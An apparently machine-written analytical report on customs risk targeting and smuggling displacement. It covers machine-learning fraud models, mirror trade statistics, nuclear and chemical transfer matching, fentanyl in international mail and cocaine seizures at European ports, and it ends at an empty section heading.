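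Another test removed one of the two kinds of connection from GraphFC. With 5 percent of labels available and 5 percent of imports inspected, its hit rate fell from 20.0 to 4.4 percent in country N but only from 53.5 to 47.3 percent in country T. The same information can thus matter much more in one country than in another, and an agency would have to test its own data to find out how much it helps.

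About half of the importers in country N did not appear in the training data. For their shipments, GraphFC's detection rate was 37.4 percent and DATE's was 10.0 percent. GraphFC also had the higher rate for new importers in country T, but DATE had the higher rate in country C. For goods codes missing from the training data, GraphFC had the higher rate in all three countries.

A new importer often brings in familiar goods, and GraphFC can use what it has learned from other records of those goods. The same approach might work for a new route if its importers and goods also appear on other routes. It would be much harder if the route, the importer and the goods were all new.

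These tests are also easier than real targeting because Singh and colleagues hid labels at random, so every large group of shipments kept some. An agency that follows its risk scores mostly inspects high-scoring shipments, and its low-scoring routes may have no labels at all. A model that copes well with random gaps could still learn to score route B as safe.

### Borrowing a model from another country

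A country with few labels could borrow knowledge from one with many. Park, Kim and Cha (2022) tested this with countries M, C, N and T in *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection*. The lending country trains a model on its most suspicious declarations. It condenses these declarations into 1,000 typical patterns, half fraudulent and half honest, and shares the patterns and the model. The borrowing country then trains the model further on its own data.

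To imitate a country with a weak customs service, the researchers kept labels for only 1 percent of the borrower's imports and assumed that officers would inspect 5 percent. They estimate that sharing could multiply the tax raised from detected fraud by 2 to 11. These multiples may not last, because a model trained on 1 percent of labels is easy to beat and the test covered only the last month of each country's data. Sharing can do harm when the two countries trade very differently, and the method includes a step that limits how much the borrower takes from the lender.

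Countries are unlikely to share raw declarations, so Park and colleagues removed or disguised the names of importers, declarants and countries. This protects trade secrets. It also means the borrowing country can learn what an undervalued television looks like but not which route it tends to take. To warn others about route B, the lending country would have to share some of the details this system leaves out.

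### Undervaluation and smuggling

Most of this research is about importers who declare too low a price to save duty. Singh and colleagues counted only undervaluation as fraud. The World Customs Organization offers DATE to customs services, and its *WCO BACUDA experts develop and share a neural network model* describes DATE's output as the risk of undervaluation and the expected extra revenue.

Undervaluation leaves traces in the declaration. The models use figures such as the price per kilogram, and a price far below normal is suspicious whatever the route. Drugs hidden among correctly priced furniture leave no such trace. The focus on revenue is also a problem, because finding the drugs may bring in no extra duty. These studies are therefore good evidence about how models learn from inspections, but their detection rates probably do not apply to smuggling.

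In *Manifest Monitoring Model as Support for Customs Risk Management*, Kuo and Chou used 176,869 import manifests from Taiwan to find six factors that help predict smuggling. Their model's predictions for 2019 were right nearly 83 percent of the time on average. This kind of accuracy is hard to interpret when violations are rare. At a port where 1 container in 200 carries contraband, a model that labeled every container clean would be right 99.5 percent of the time but find no contraband.

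### An experiment that removes whole routes

None of these studies removes a whole route from the data. Their records would not have allowed a proper test, because the declarations used by Kim, Mai and colleagues have a single field for the country and none for the ports along the way. *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few* (2023), which asked language models whether customs declarations were fraudulent, used data that listed the countries of departure and origin but no stops in between.

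The same experiment could include newer models. The World Customs Organization's *Detailed Report on the Adoption of AI and ML in Customs* (2026) has sections on advanced models, generative AI, and systems that keep an officer involved in the decision. A stronger model may rank declarations better, but using one does not add inspection results from route B.

The experiment needs a country that inspected nearly everything, and shipping lines' status messages to supply the full routes. Researchers would choose one route and prepare five versions of the training data:

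- the complete records;
- the same records without any inspection results for that route;
- the records without the same number of inspection results, chosen at random from all routes;
- the records with one leg of the route deleted from each declaration;
- the records without any declarations for that route.

They would train a model on each version, use it to rank the same later shipments, and calculate detection rates for the chosen route and for all traffic. In the last two versions, they would delete the same leg or declarations from the later shipments too. Comparing the second version with the third would separate the effect of selective labels from the effect of having fewer labels. Comparing the first with the fourth would show how much a missing leg matters when the model still has the importer, the goods and the price. In the fifth version, the model could not select anything on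 the missing route, so they would ask how many random checks from another list, such as a stow plan, would make up for that.

Researchers should repeat the test for several routes and several shares of random inspections, since one route could easily be a special case. They could also move some of the later frauds onto the chosen route, to imitate smugglers who have noticed that nobody inspects it.

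A customs service could run a rougher version of the test without new data. It could treat the country of origin as the route, hide every inspection result for one country and see how quickly the model stops choosing that country's goods. Kim, Mai and colleagues have published their simulation code, which customs officers can run on their own records.

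## Comparing the sender's record with the receiver's

In international trade, the sending country usually makes an official record of the export and the receiving country makes one of the import. Officers can compare the two without opening a container. If the records disagree, either one of them is wrong or the countries count differently. Economists call trade figures compared in this way mirror statistics.

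Suppose the garden furniture from Haiphong faces an extra US duty on Vietnamese goods, and the importer falsely declares that it was made in South Korea. An officer with only that declaration would see an ordinary shipment from Busan. But Vietnam would record furniture exports to the United States that are missing from the US figures for imports from Vietnam, and the United States would record imports of South Korean furniture that South Korea never recorded exporting. Together, the two mismatches suggest that the origin is false and that the declared route leaves out a leg from Vietnam.

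The method needs two parties that keep records separately, as shipping lines and importers do. In principle, it could also compare a maker's AI chip sales with the chips installed in data centres.

### Missing imports in China

Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. Importers who declare less pay less tax, so the researchers expected to find more missing imports among heavily taxed products. They measured the gap for each product as

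gap = log(exports reported by Hong Kong) − log(imports reported by China)

They then estimated how the gap changed with the tax rate (tariff plus value-added tax). Their main sample covered 1,663 products in 1998, when China's tariffs did not change during the year. Each additional percentage point of tax was associated with a gap about 3 percent larger. This implies that if one product's tax rate were 10 points higher than another's, China would record about a quarter less of it for the same exports from Hong Kong.

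The size of the gap by itself is a poor measure of evasion. The average gap was negative, meaning that for a typical product China reported more imports than Hong Kong reported exports. This is probably because most of Hong Kong's exports to China came from somewhere else. China should record American goods shipped through Hong Kong as imports from the United States, but its customs officers sometimes seem to have attributed them to Hong Kong. That raised China's figures for imports from Hong Kong and could have hidden a lot of missing imports.

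Fisman and Wei dealt with this by studying how the gap varied with the tax rate. China taxed goods from Hong Kong and goods passing through it at the same rate, so importers gained nothing by confusing the two, and there was no obvious reason for the confusion to be more common among heavily taxed products. They also left out products for which direct exports were less than 1 percent of Hong Kong's total exports to China. Other cut-offs gave similar results.

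Much of the evasion seems to have involved declaring goods as similar products with lower taxes. A product's gap tended to be larger when the taxes on similar products were low. For example, tax rates within narrow categories of furniture differed by 20 points on average in 1996, and the gap was 64 percent higher for the most heavily taxed items than for the least taxed. After China introduced uniform tax rates for furniture in 1997, that difference shrank to about 3 percent.

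After allowing for this relabelling, the researchers found no evidence that importers under-reported total quantities. The main problem was therefore false entries in declarations rather than shipments missing from the records. However, this comparison would not detect goods that left Hong Kong without an export record.

Two further results support the tax explanation. The gap did not rise with the tax rate for products fully exempt from tariffs. It also changed when tax rates changed between 1997 and 1998, which makes it less likely that some permanent feature of the heavily taxed products was responsible. The effect was small at low tax rates and rose markedly only above about 34 percent, which would make sense if evasion has a fixed cost, as in Yang's model of importers switching between methods.

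A customs agency could use such gaps to give more weight to a product that importers often relabel. It could not tell from national totals which importers were doing it, so it would need to match individual shipments or inspect some of them.

### Evasion through a middleman

An intermediary makes matching harder because it divides the trade into two transactions. Fisman and Wei describe Taiwanese goods exported to China with Hong Kong listed as the destination because Taiwan banned direct trade. Traders sometimes changed the shipping labels on the way or in a Hong Kong warehouse. Taiwan could then record an export to Hong Kong while China recorded an import from Taiwan, so the two records of the same goods would not match.

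Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (2008), asked whether importers also used Hong Kong middlemen to evade tariffs. They combined the export records of 29 countries with Hong Kong's records of goods it passed on to China from 1996 to 2001. For each product, they calculated

indirect share = exports through Hong Kong ÷ (exports through Hong Kong + direct exports)

Sending goods through Hong Kong did not legally lower the tariff, yet the share sent that way rose by 0.29 percentage points for each one-point increase in the Chinese tariff. Raising the tariff from zero to its average of 19 percent would therefore add about 5.5 points to the indirect share. That share averaged about 23 percent, so the researchers concluded that evasion might account for nearly a quarter of the indirect trade.

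That fraction may be too high. When each product was compared only with itself over time, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.17 points. By the same calculation, evasion would account for 9 to 14 percent of the trade through Hong Kong. These lower estimates account better for permanent differences between products, such as how much they need a specialist dealer, but tariff changes during a year may have made some of the estimates too low.

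Traders can have legitimate reasons to use a middleman, including cheaper transport and help with checking quality. Fisman and colleagues found the link between tariffs and indirect trade both for standardised goods and for goods that vary in quality, and controlling for trade volume did not change it. The link disappeared for products whose imports were nearly all exempt from tariffs. Tariff evasion explains this pattern well, although the researchers did not observe it directly.

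A stop in Hong Kong was therefore weak evidence of evasion by itself, but it was more suspicious for a heavily taxed product than for a duty-free one.

### Matching reports of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, compares the sender's and receiver's reports of individual shipments, a process it calls transit matching. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements must supply these reports within set periods, while nuclear-weapon states supply them voluntarily, according to Gilligan's summary of an earlier study for the US government.

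The IAEA received reports of about 900,000 nuclear-material transactions a year, about 500,000 of them transfers, according to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016). The agency's software could match about 95 percent of transfers within a country but only 25 percent of transfers between countries. Staff had to try to match the rest.

Even a small share of cross-border transfers can therefore create much of the work. If one transfer in ten crossed a border, the software would leave 22,500 domestic transfers and 37,500 foreign ones unmatched.

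The sender's and receiver's records can fail to match automatically even when no material is missing. The receiver may use its own name for the batch or report its own measurement of the weight. A nuclear-weapon state may voluntarily report a shipment that the state at the other end does not report. Gilligan and colleagues also describe an exercise in which a ship developed mechanical trouble and returned to port after the sender had reported the export.

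One recommendation is that receivers first report the sender's batch name and weight, then submit any corrections. This makes it easier to pair the sender's report with the receiver's. It also makes the first comparison less informative, because a receiver who copies the sender's weight will match it even if some material is missing. A match is good evidence that everything arrived only if the receiver weighs the material and reports any difference.

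A shared identification number would avoid some of this trouble. At the time of *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness*, states did not have to include container numbers in their reports. If the sender and receiver both reported the number, the software could identify the shipment by its container and use the two weights to check its contents.

The IAEA regularly sends states lists of unmatched transfers, and some have stayed unresolved for years or even decades. Gilligan and colleagues suggest that states name one contact for questions about these transfers and deal directly with their main trading partners. They also suggest agreements under which the sender gives notice of a shipment and the receiver promptly confirms its arrival. Customs agencies could use similar agreements to spot a missing shipment within days, instead of waiting for annual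 trade figures.

### Discrepancies in chemical declarations

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares annual totals. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare how much of each listed chemical they traded with each country. The treaty groups the chemicals into schedules, and those in Schedules 2 and 3 have legitimate industrial uses as well as possible uses in weapons.

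The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that a discrepancy exists if the sending and receiving countries' figures for a chemical differ by more than its declaration threshold. The threshold ranges from 1 kilogram to 1 tonne for Schedule 2 chemicals and is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals.

Declarations for 2023 listed 1,613 transfers of these chemicals between members, according to the OPCW (2025). Of these, 807 were above the threshold, and 567 of those (70 percent) showed discrepancies, which involved 89 countries. The rate had hardly changed since 2019, when 581 of 817 transfers (71 percent) showed discrepancies, according to OPCW figures that the Stimson Center cites.

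These discrepancy rates are very high for a treaty meant to control chemical weapons, but they are poor evidence of diversion. If nearly all the transfers were honest, about 70 percent of honest transfers produced a discrepancy. Even if every diverted transfer also produced one, Bayes' rule implies that a discrepancy would multiply the odds of diversion by only 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4.

Investigating discrepancies can make them a much stronger signal of diversion. Suppose that after follow-up questions, only 5 percent of honest transfers still have an unexplained discrepancy, compared with 90 percent of diverted transfers. Finding one would then multiply the odds of diversion by 18.

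### Honest reasons for a mismatch

Some mistakes are very simple. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) mentions officials who enter litres instead of kilograms, and countries that disagree about whether "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes or fifteen hundred. Others arise when two countries follow different rules or name the same substance differently. The OPCW gives these examples:

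| Reason | Exporter's figure | Importer's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter counts weaker mixtures than importer does | 25.8 tonnes | 21 tonnes | 4.8-tonne discrepancy |
| Exporting country leaves out companies that each sold less than the threshold | 1.2 tonnes | 2.6 tonnes | 1.4-tonne discrepancy |
| Exporter records 20 tonnes under the wrong chemical | 55 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 35-tonne discrepancy |
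| Exporter records a mixture, importer records its two ingredients | 58 tonnes | 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes | Three discrepancies |

In the third example, correcting the mistake reduces the exporter's figure to 35 tonnes. The remaining difference of 15 tonnes is below the Schedule 3 threshold, so the OPCW no longer counts it. The threshold saves work on small errors but may also hide small diversions.

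One shipment can create two discrepancies if a chemical leaves in December and arrives in January, because the exporter declares it in one year and the importer in the next. Late declarations can also create discrepancies, because the OPCW may compare the figures before a missing declaration arrives. Only 76 of the 102 countries that submitted annual declarations of past activities in 2024 did so on time.

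Records can also disagree because the sender mistakes a transit country for the destination. In an example from the OPCW's *Guide pour remplir le formulaire de réponse relatif aux disparités* (2024), a ship carries a chemical from country A to country B, where a warehouse stores it until a train takes it to country C. Under the OPCW's guidelines, B is only a transit country. A should declare an export to C, but mistakenly declares one to B. B correctly declares nothing, and C correctly declares an import from A. As a result, A's declared export has no matching import in B's records, and C's declared import has no matching export in A's.

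These two discrepancies cancel out when the agency adds up all of A's exports and compares them with everyone's imports from A. The two from the December shipment also cancel out if the agency adds the years together. Diverted goods are more likely to leave an export with no corresponding import anywhere. An agency could therefore look for discrepancies of equal and opposite size before asking about diversion. This would not resolve discrepancies caused by different thresholds, and it could pair unrelated transfers whose discrepancies happen to match.

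In other cases, governments recheck their figures and find no error. The reply form lets a country confirm its original number, which may leave the discrepancy unexplained.

### Goods that do not reach the declared destination

The same comparison can help find false transit, where an exporter declares goods for a third country but they stay in a country along the way. Trade through Russia to Central Asia carries this risk. The EU restricted many exports to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but European firms kept trading with Kazakhstan, and the usual land route from Europe to Kazakhstan crosses Russia.

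Suppose EU countries record €100 million of exports of a restricted type of machine part to Kazakhstan in one year, and Kazakhstan records €60 million of imports of them from the EU. The missing €40 million of parts may have stayed in Russia. Some may have arrived after the end of the year, or Kazakhstan may have recorded them as Russian because the buyer dealt with a Russian wholesaler. Importers could also have declared low values to pay less duty.

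Investigators could use Fisman and Wei's approach to separate these explanations by comparing the restricted part with similar parts that firms can legally sell to Russia. If 10 percent of the unrestricted parts were missing from Kazakhstan's figures, compared with 40 percent of the restricted ones, late arrivals and ordinary recording errors would probably account for only about a quarter of the restricted gap. Comparing shipment weights would also help, because declaring a low price does not change a shipment's weight.

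The mismatch would suggest diversion but would not prove that any particular shipment was diverted. Officers would still need to ask whether the named buyer received the goods, or find a record of the truck or train crossing into Kazakhstan.

If goods reach Kazakhstan and then go back to Russia, the EU's export record and Kazakhstan's import record would still match, and both could be accurate. Investigators would need a third record showing what the Kazakh buyer did with the goods. Kazakhstan and Russia belong to the same customs union, so there may be no ordinary customs declaration for the return to Russia.

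### When there is no independent second record

Matching fails if sender and receiver agree on a false value or description. It can also fail without collusion, because the two records may have the same source. In another of the OPCW's examples, a trading company has its headquarters in country A but ships a chemical from country C. The importing country relies on the company's documents and wrongly names A as the exporter. C's correct declaration exposes the mistake. If C had relied on the same documents, it might have left the export out, and the company could have been the source of every official record.

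Sometimes only one end has to report. Seven members of the chemical-weapons treaty declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three countries outside it. Those countries have no duty to declare what arrived, so the OPCW has no import declarations to compare with the exporters' figures. Free ports can cause a similar problem among treaty members, because the government responsible for a free port may not know about all the chemicals that pass through it.

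If neither the sender nor the receiver reports a transfer, comparing their records will not reveal it. Activity within one country may have no second party to report it. By the end of 2024, Syria had amended its initial chemical-weapons declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and activities involving six chemical warfare agents. The OPCW still did not consider the declaration accurate and complete. Comparing trade records might have helped trace imported ingredients, but it could not have revealed a facility that made no declared transfers.

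## What happened when declaration rules or controls changed

In the route game, violators move at once to whichever route has the lower detection rate. Real smugglers know less and have to pay to switch routes, so the model cannot predict how many will move or how quickly. Changes in rules and controls provide some evidence of how smugglers respond. Criminologists call it displacement when violations shift to routes or methods that officers check less. This may have happened in mail to the United States after Congress required data about parcels, and in European ports after controls on cocaine became stricter.

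### International post to the United States

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required private carriers such as FedEx and DHL to send customs officers data about each package before it arrived. It left the Treasury Secretary and the Postmaster General to decide whether to require the same for packages sent by post, and they never decided. About 500 million packages a year came by post, and for years almost none had advance data.

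Some smugglers knew about this gap. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Combatting the Opioid Crisis* (2022), the record of a December 2020 hearing, the subcommittee's staff emailed six online sellers in China that offered fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. All six preferred to ship by post, and one guaranteed delivery only if the buyer chose postal shipping. The post may also have been cheaper, but a lower price would not explain the guarantee.

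The Synthetics Trafficking and Overdose Prevention (STOP) Act became law in October 2018. It required the US Postal Service to send CBP advance electronic data, a short declaration of the sender's and recipient's names and addresses, the contents, the weight and the declared value. CBP uses the data to choose parcels and asks the Postal Service to hold them for inspection. The law set targets for the share of parcels with this data: 70 percent of all parcels and 100 percent of those from China by the end of 2018, and 100 percent of all parcels by the end of 2020.

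The Postal Service missed these targets. The share of parcels with data rose from 26 percent in 2017 to 57 percent in January 2019 and 67 percent in January 2020, then fell to 54 percent by October 2020, after the pandemic disrupted international mail. (One senator put the share in late 2017 at roughly 60 percent, but the Postal Service's testimony supports the lower figure.) Most of the rise had happened by January 2019, three months after the law passed. Much of it probably came before the law, from pressure on foreign postal services while Congress was investigating.

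Coverage differed widely between countries. By December 2020, more than 85 percent of parcels from China had data, compared with less than a quarter of those from the United Kingdom. CBP issued its regulation, *Mandatory Advance Electronic Information for International Mail Shipments*, in March 2021, although it was due in October 2019.

The law lets CBP exempt countries that lack the technology, send little mail and pose a low risk. FEDagent's *CBP, USPS Failed to Fully Inspect Overseas Mail for Opioids* reports that CBP exempted 148 countries in 2021 and 128 in 2022 without documenting its reasons. The exemptions matter less than their number suggests, because most of the countries are small. In a letter republished by Vote Smart, senators quoted an official estimate that countries without an exemption would account for 95 percent of inbound mail in 2022.

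That 95 percent is the share of mail that was supposed to have data, and the share that actually had it could have been lower. At the earlier volume of 500 million packages a year, the exempt 5 percent would be 25 million packages. A CBP official told the subcommittee that traffickers would try to exploit any weakness, and that CBP would watch for unusual changes in the volume of mail from each country. Monitoring volume could reveal a large shift, but a few hundred drug parcels would hardly change a country's total.

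The data also does not describe a parcel's route. If a seller sends drugs to a second country and someone there mails them onward, the data can be accurate about the second sender but omit the first leg.

### Whether the data improved targeting

In 2017, GAO's *International Mail Security* recommended that CBP compare the costs and benefits of using electronic data to choose parcels for inspection with those of other methods. CBP and the Postal Service agreed, and GAO later recorded the recommendation as implemented. But when DHS OIG (2023) audited the nine facilities that receive international mail, it found that CBP had not evaluated whether its screening was effective.

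CBP officers also choose mail without data-based targeting, by X-raying mail from certain countries, using dogs and relying on experience. According to HSToday, a homeland-security news site, auditors saw officers seize some of the parcels chosen this way, but officers formally recorded the outcome only when they seized something. CBP therefore knows how many finds came from these checks but not how many checks there were, so it cannot calculate a hit rate to compare with the one for data-based targeting. Government Executive (2023) reports that CBP disputed the audit but accepted most of its recommendations.

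Targeting also fails if postal staff don't hold the flagged parcels. The Postal Service's inspector general found that staff failed to hold 12 percent of the packages CBP flagged in 2018, down from a third two years earlier, according to Government Executive (2019). CBP had data on 57 percent of parcels, and staff held 88 percent of those it flagged. If drug parcels were as likely as other parcels to have data, even perfect scoring could have stopped only about half of them.

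Inspection was another bottleneck. DHS OIG's *CBP Faced Challenges in its Inspection Processes and Physical Security* examined the mail facility at New York's John F. Kennedy airport, which received 1.3 million pieces of mail during the auditors' visit in June 2019. CBP did not inspect mail from high-risk countries in time, which created backlogs, and it released some mail without inspecting it. The public version leaves out how much CBP inspected.

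So the audits provide little evidence that the data improved CBP's hit rate. The data could still have deterred smugglers, who did not know how often a flagged parcel got through.

### Why fentanyl disappeared from the post

CBP's testimony to the subcommittee shows an abrupt fall in the fentanyl it seized in mail from China, followed by a large rise in seizures at the land border:

| Fiscal year | Seizures in mail from China | Weight of those seizures | Seized at land ports of entry | Seized between ports of entry |
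|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 263 | 91.2 lb | – | – |
| 2019 | 15 | under 1 lb | 2,575 lb | 226 lb |
| 2020 | 4 | just over 1 lb | 3,967 lb | 809 lb |

If sellers had posted as many parcels in 2019 as in 2018, the detection rate would have had to fall by 94 percent in a year when CBP was receiving more data. That is hard to believe, so most sellers had probably stopped posting fentanyl directly from China. The pandemic cannot explain the change because most of it came earlier.

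The cause is less clear because two changes happened at about the same time, and either could have driven sellers out. The United States was collecting more data, and in 2019 China brought chemical variants of fentanyl under drug control. A State Department official said the Chinese change had led to a crackdown on laboratories and websites.

Counterfeit goods offer a rough comparison, because they were subject to the data requirement but not to China's drug law. China and Hong Kong still accounted for 79 percent of the more than 26,000 counterfeit seizures CBP made in fiscal 2020. The requirement evidently did not deter every kind of violator, which gives some support to the view that China's law mattered. The support is weak because the counterfeit figures cover all forms of transport and someone who sells fake handbags risks much less than a drug dealer.

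The quantities do not fit well with the view, expressed by senators and officials at the hearing, that smuggling had shifted from the mail to the land border. Land seizures rose by 1,975 pounds between 2019 and 2020, about 20 times the weight seized in mail from China at its peak. Even if the mailed fentanyl was ten times as pure as the fentanyl seized at the border, it was equivalent to only 912 pounds. Missed parcels could account for the difference, but producers in Mexico were also expanding for reasons of their own.

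The figures also don't show whether the same sellers changed routes. Some Chinese sellers may have started supplying ingredients to Mexico, while others may have quit and left their customers to Mexican producers. Fentanyl reaches the United States by a new route in both cases, but the original violators switched to it only in the first.

Some of the new supply was still mailed. By 2020, more than 97 percent of the Postal Service's opioid seizures were in domestic mail, concentrated near the Mexican border. Dealers apparently brought the drugs over land and mailed them inside the country, where no customs declaration is required.

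The Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group, claims that virtually all China Post mail now has advance data, but argues that CBP receives far too many parcels to inspect properly. In 2025 the United States ended duty-free entry for low-value parcels. Senders who owe duty can save money by declaring a lower price or a different origin, so near-complete data could come with more false entries. The change will also make it harder to measure the data's effect, because if duties reduce the number of parcels, officers can inspect a larger share of them, and the detection rate could rise even if the data does nothing.

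### Cocaine seizures in European ports

The European case involves tighter inspections rather than a new declaration. Antwerp, Rotterdam and Hamburg had become Europe's main entry points for cocaine, and they responded with stricter controls, international cooperation and measures against corruption. Seizures then fell steeply. The table shows tonnes of cocaine seized, with figures from The Brussels Times' *Antwerp Port remains 'most popular' destination for Latin American drug mafia*, Belga's *Belgian customs seize 55 tonnes of cocaine at Antwerp port*, The Brussels Times' *Cocaine seizures fall sharply in the Port of Rotterdam* and NL Times' *Customs seized nearly 24,500 kg of cocaine last year* (2026).

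| Port | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antwerp | 121.1 | 44.2 | 55 |
| Rotterdam | 45.5 | 26 | 11.5 |
| Vlissingen | 11.3 | 12.6 | 7.3 |

The Dutch figures for 2023 and 2024 include police seizures, while those for 2025 cover customs seizures only. This makes little difference at Rotterdam but matters at Vlissingen, a smaller port in the south-west. DutchNews' *Customs seize less cocaine but cannabis shipments surge* (2026) gives a customs count for Vlissingen of almost 9.6 tonnes in 2024, so customs seizures there fell by about a quarter.

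A few large finds can change an annual total. Belga's *Over 16 tonnes of cocaine seized at port of Antwerp* covers the first half of 2025, which implies that seizures in the second half came to about 39 tonnes. Just before Christmas, customs found 5.7 tonnes of that in one container, under bananas from Ecuador. Without that find, Antwerp's total would have risen by about 5 tonnes in 2025 instead of 11.

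Dutch seizures outside Rotterdam were 13 tonnes in both 2024 and 2025, calculated by subtracting Rotterdam from the national customs totals in DutchNews. They should have risen if traffickers had simply moved from Rotterdam to smaller Dutch ports. Seizures in Amsterdam totalled 4.7 tonnes in 2025, but almost all of this came from two shipments hidden in wood from West Africa, according to NL Times.

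There is more evidence of movement across Europe as a whole. In its World Drug Report 2026, UNODC found that seizures in 2024 fell sharply at Antwerp and Rotterdam but rose at many smaller ports. National totals rose in France, Spain and the United Kingdom. The head of Belgian customs, Kristian Vanderwaeren, also pointed to a large find at Dunkirk in northern France.

Seizures understate displacement if officers at the new ports find a smaller share of what arrives. Suppose customs detects 20 percent of the cocaine at a large port and 5 percent at a small one, and traffickers move 50 tonnes from the large port to the small one. Seizures fall by 10 tonnes at the large port and rise by 2.5 tonnes at the small one. Total seizures drop by 7.5 tonnes, although traffickers are shipping as much as before.

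### Other explanations for the fall

A drop in cocaine shipments probably does not explain the lower seizures. *The white mirage* (2026), an article on the Catalan government security blog Notes de Seguretat, reports that wholesale and retail prices fell in several Western European countries and that there was no sign of a shortage. Lower demand can also reduce prices, but it would be a strange coincidence for demand to fall in several countries at once.

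Seizures closer to the source suggest the same. Authorities in South American source and transit countries intercepted 91 tonnes of cocaine bound for Belgium in 2024, up from 80 tonnes in 2023, according to Belga's *Customs intercepted 44 tonnes of cocaine at port of Antwerp in 2024*. Better police work there could account for the increase even if exports fell. But the extra 11 tonnes would explain only a small part of the 77-tonne fall in seizures at Antwerp.

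Fewer inspections probably did not cause the decline. NL Times reports that Rotterdam increased its inspections, and Vlissingen took on more officers and sniffer dogs in 2025. Antwerp made more seizures in 2024 than ever before, even though their total weight fell by almost two thirds.

That last pattern suggests that traffickers changed how they packed their cocaine. Antwerp had 13 seizures of more than two tonnes in 2023 and two in 2024. Vanderwaeren attributed the drop to criminals spreading their risk by sending smaller loads. The EU Drugs Agency's *Seaports monitoring the EU's floodgates for illicit drugs* (2025) had still described large shipments as the norm.

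Splitting the loads explains the number of seizures better than their weight. Suppose customs finds each load with a probability of 10 percent. A trafficker then loses 200 kg on average whether he sends two tonnes in one container or in ten loads of 200 kg. Splitting raises his chance of losing at least one load from 10 to 65 percent, but makes it almost certain that he won't lose everything. Customs would therefore make more seizures but find the same total weight on average. For the weight to fall by two thirds, small loads must be harder to find, or less cocaine must be coming through the port.

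Better concealment could make cocaine shipments harder to find. Traffickers use chemical processes to disguise cocaine in other materials. Officers in Rotterdam found 633 kg inside plastic avocados. Traffickers have also dropped cocaine at sea before the ship reached port. Some loads got through. The Loadstar, a shipping news site, reports that grocery staff across Europe found cocaine in banana crates that northern European ports had handled.

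Concealment alone would not increase finds at smaller ports, but closer inspection there might, and Amsterdam has since installed a permanent scanner. Most likely, traffickers changed both their routes and their methods, though the published figures do not show how much each change contributed. GI-TOC, which researches organised crime, calls the decline "criminal adaptation at its finest". Traffickers probably did adapt, but tighter controls may also have stopped some shipments altogether.

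### NarcoLogic, a simulation of traffickers and patrols

Simulations can include undetected shipments. *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) presents NarcoLogic, a simulation of cocaine trafficking through Central America to the United States. The researchers built it to explain why the trade kept spreading to new places despite decades of interdiction, the interception of drugs on the way to their market.

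NarcoLogic is an agent-based model, in which simulated actors follow simple rules and the researchers observe what emerges. It has three kinds of actor:

- two rival trafficking organisations, which open and close transfer points across the region;
- local transporters, who each run one transfer point and decide where to send the cocaine next;
- a single interdiction force, which decides which stretches of route to police.

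Each step of the simulation represents a month. Cocaine costs $4,500 per kilogram in Panama and $4.46 more for every kilometre it travels north. Traffickers earn most by using few intermediaries, but long trips are easier to intercept. The interdiction force polices up to 125 stretches in the baseline, and favours those where it expects to succeed or has made large seizures. If a shipment uses a policed stretch, the force seizes the whole shipment.

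Traffickers learn from experience. If patrols have intercepted shipments on a stretch in I of the past t months, a trafficker estimates the risk there as

risk = (I + 2) ÷ (t + 2.5)

The estimate is 80 percent with no experience, 14 percent after a year without a seizure, and 21 percent after a year with one seizure. An organisation opens new transfer points elsewhere when its monthly losses exceed what it will tolerate, and closes its riskiest ones to save money when losses are lower.

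In the simulation, traffickers first used direct routes to the northern countries. These were the most profitable but also the easiest to intercept, so they gradually adopted shorter hops further south. Shipments typically reached Panama between 2006 and 2008. Traffickers used one or a few transfer points when they entered an area, then split the flow among many after seizures.

Magliocca and colleagues then varied how many stretches the force could police. More policing raised the weight of cocaine seized and made deliveries smaller, much as happened at Antwerp. It did not reduce the number of active transfer points, and increasing it beyond the baseline did not raise the total value seized. One likely reason is that traffickers lost more of their cocaine in the south, where it is cheaper. At the model's prices, a kilogram in Panama is worth about half as much as one that has travelled 1,000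 km north.

### How well the simulation fitted the observed movements

The researchers compared the model's results with the Consolidated Counterdrug Database, the US government's record of known cocaine movements in the region. The model reproduced the southward shift. Its volumes were broadly consistent with the recorded ones in seven of the eight districts they examined, all except Petén in northern Guatemala. The timing of rises and falls showed a statistically significant match in four districts and in Costa Rica.

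A second version of the model had only local transporters and no trafficking organisations. It did much worse, predicting no cocaine in some remote areas where the database recorded it. This is good evidence that somebody coordinates routes across the region.

The researchers had tuned the model to some of the same data, which makes the match less impressive. They took the total volume of cocaine from the database and adjusted other settings to fit six places, including Costa Rica and two of the four matching districts. The other two matching districts, Colón in Honduras and Atlántico Sur in Nicaragua, are not among those six, so they are a fairer test.

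The database also has gaps. *Reliable drug war data*, a paper that defends the database's quality, describes it as a record of all known trafficking events, which leaves out any that went undetected. If patrols notice more cocaine in the places they watch, the database and a model fitted to it will reflect where the patrols were.

Magliocca and colleagues conclude that interdiction made trafficking as widespread as it is. Their simulation shows that this is possible, since simple rules about profit and risk are enough to produce the spread. It is weaker evidence that interdiction was the actual cause, because the researchers wrote the rule that makes traffickers open new transfer points after losses, and both versions of the simulation they compared with the database included interdiction. A boom in cocaine production or a change of government could also have moved the routes.

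Magliocca, Price and colleagues (2022), in *Coupling agent-based simulation and spatial optimization models*, later tested whether better planning would help by letting the simulated interdiction force place its patrols optimally. Traffickers still found routes outside the known set the force targeted. Adding patrols again raised the volume seized, but each seized shipment was worth less, and the number of active transfer points rose or stayed the same.

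### How fast and how completely violators move

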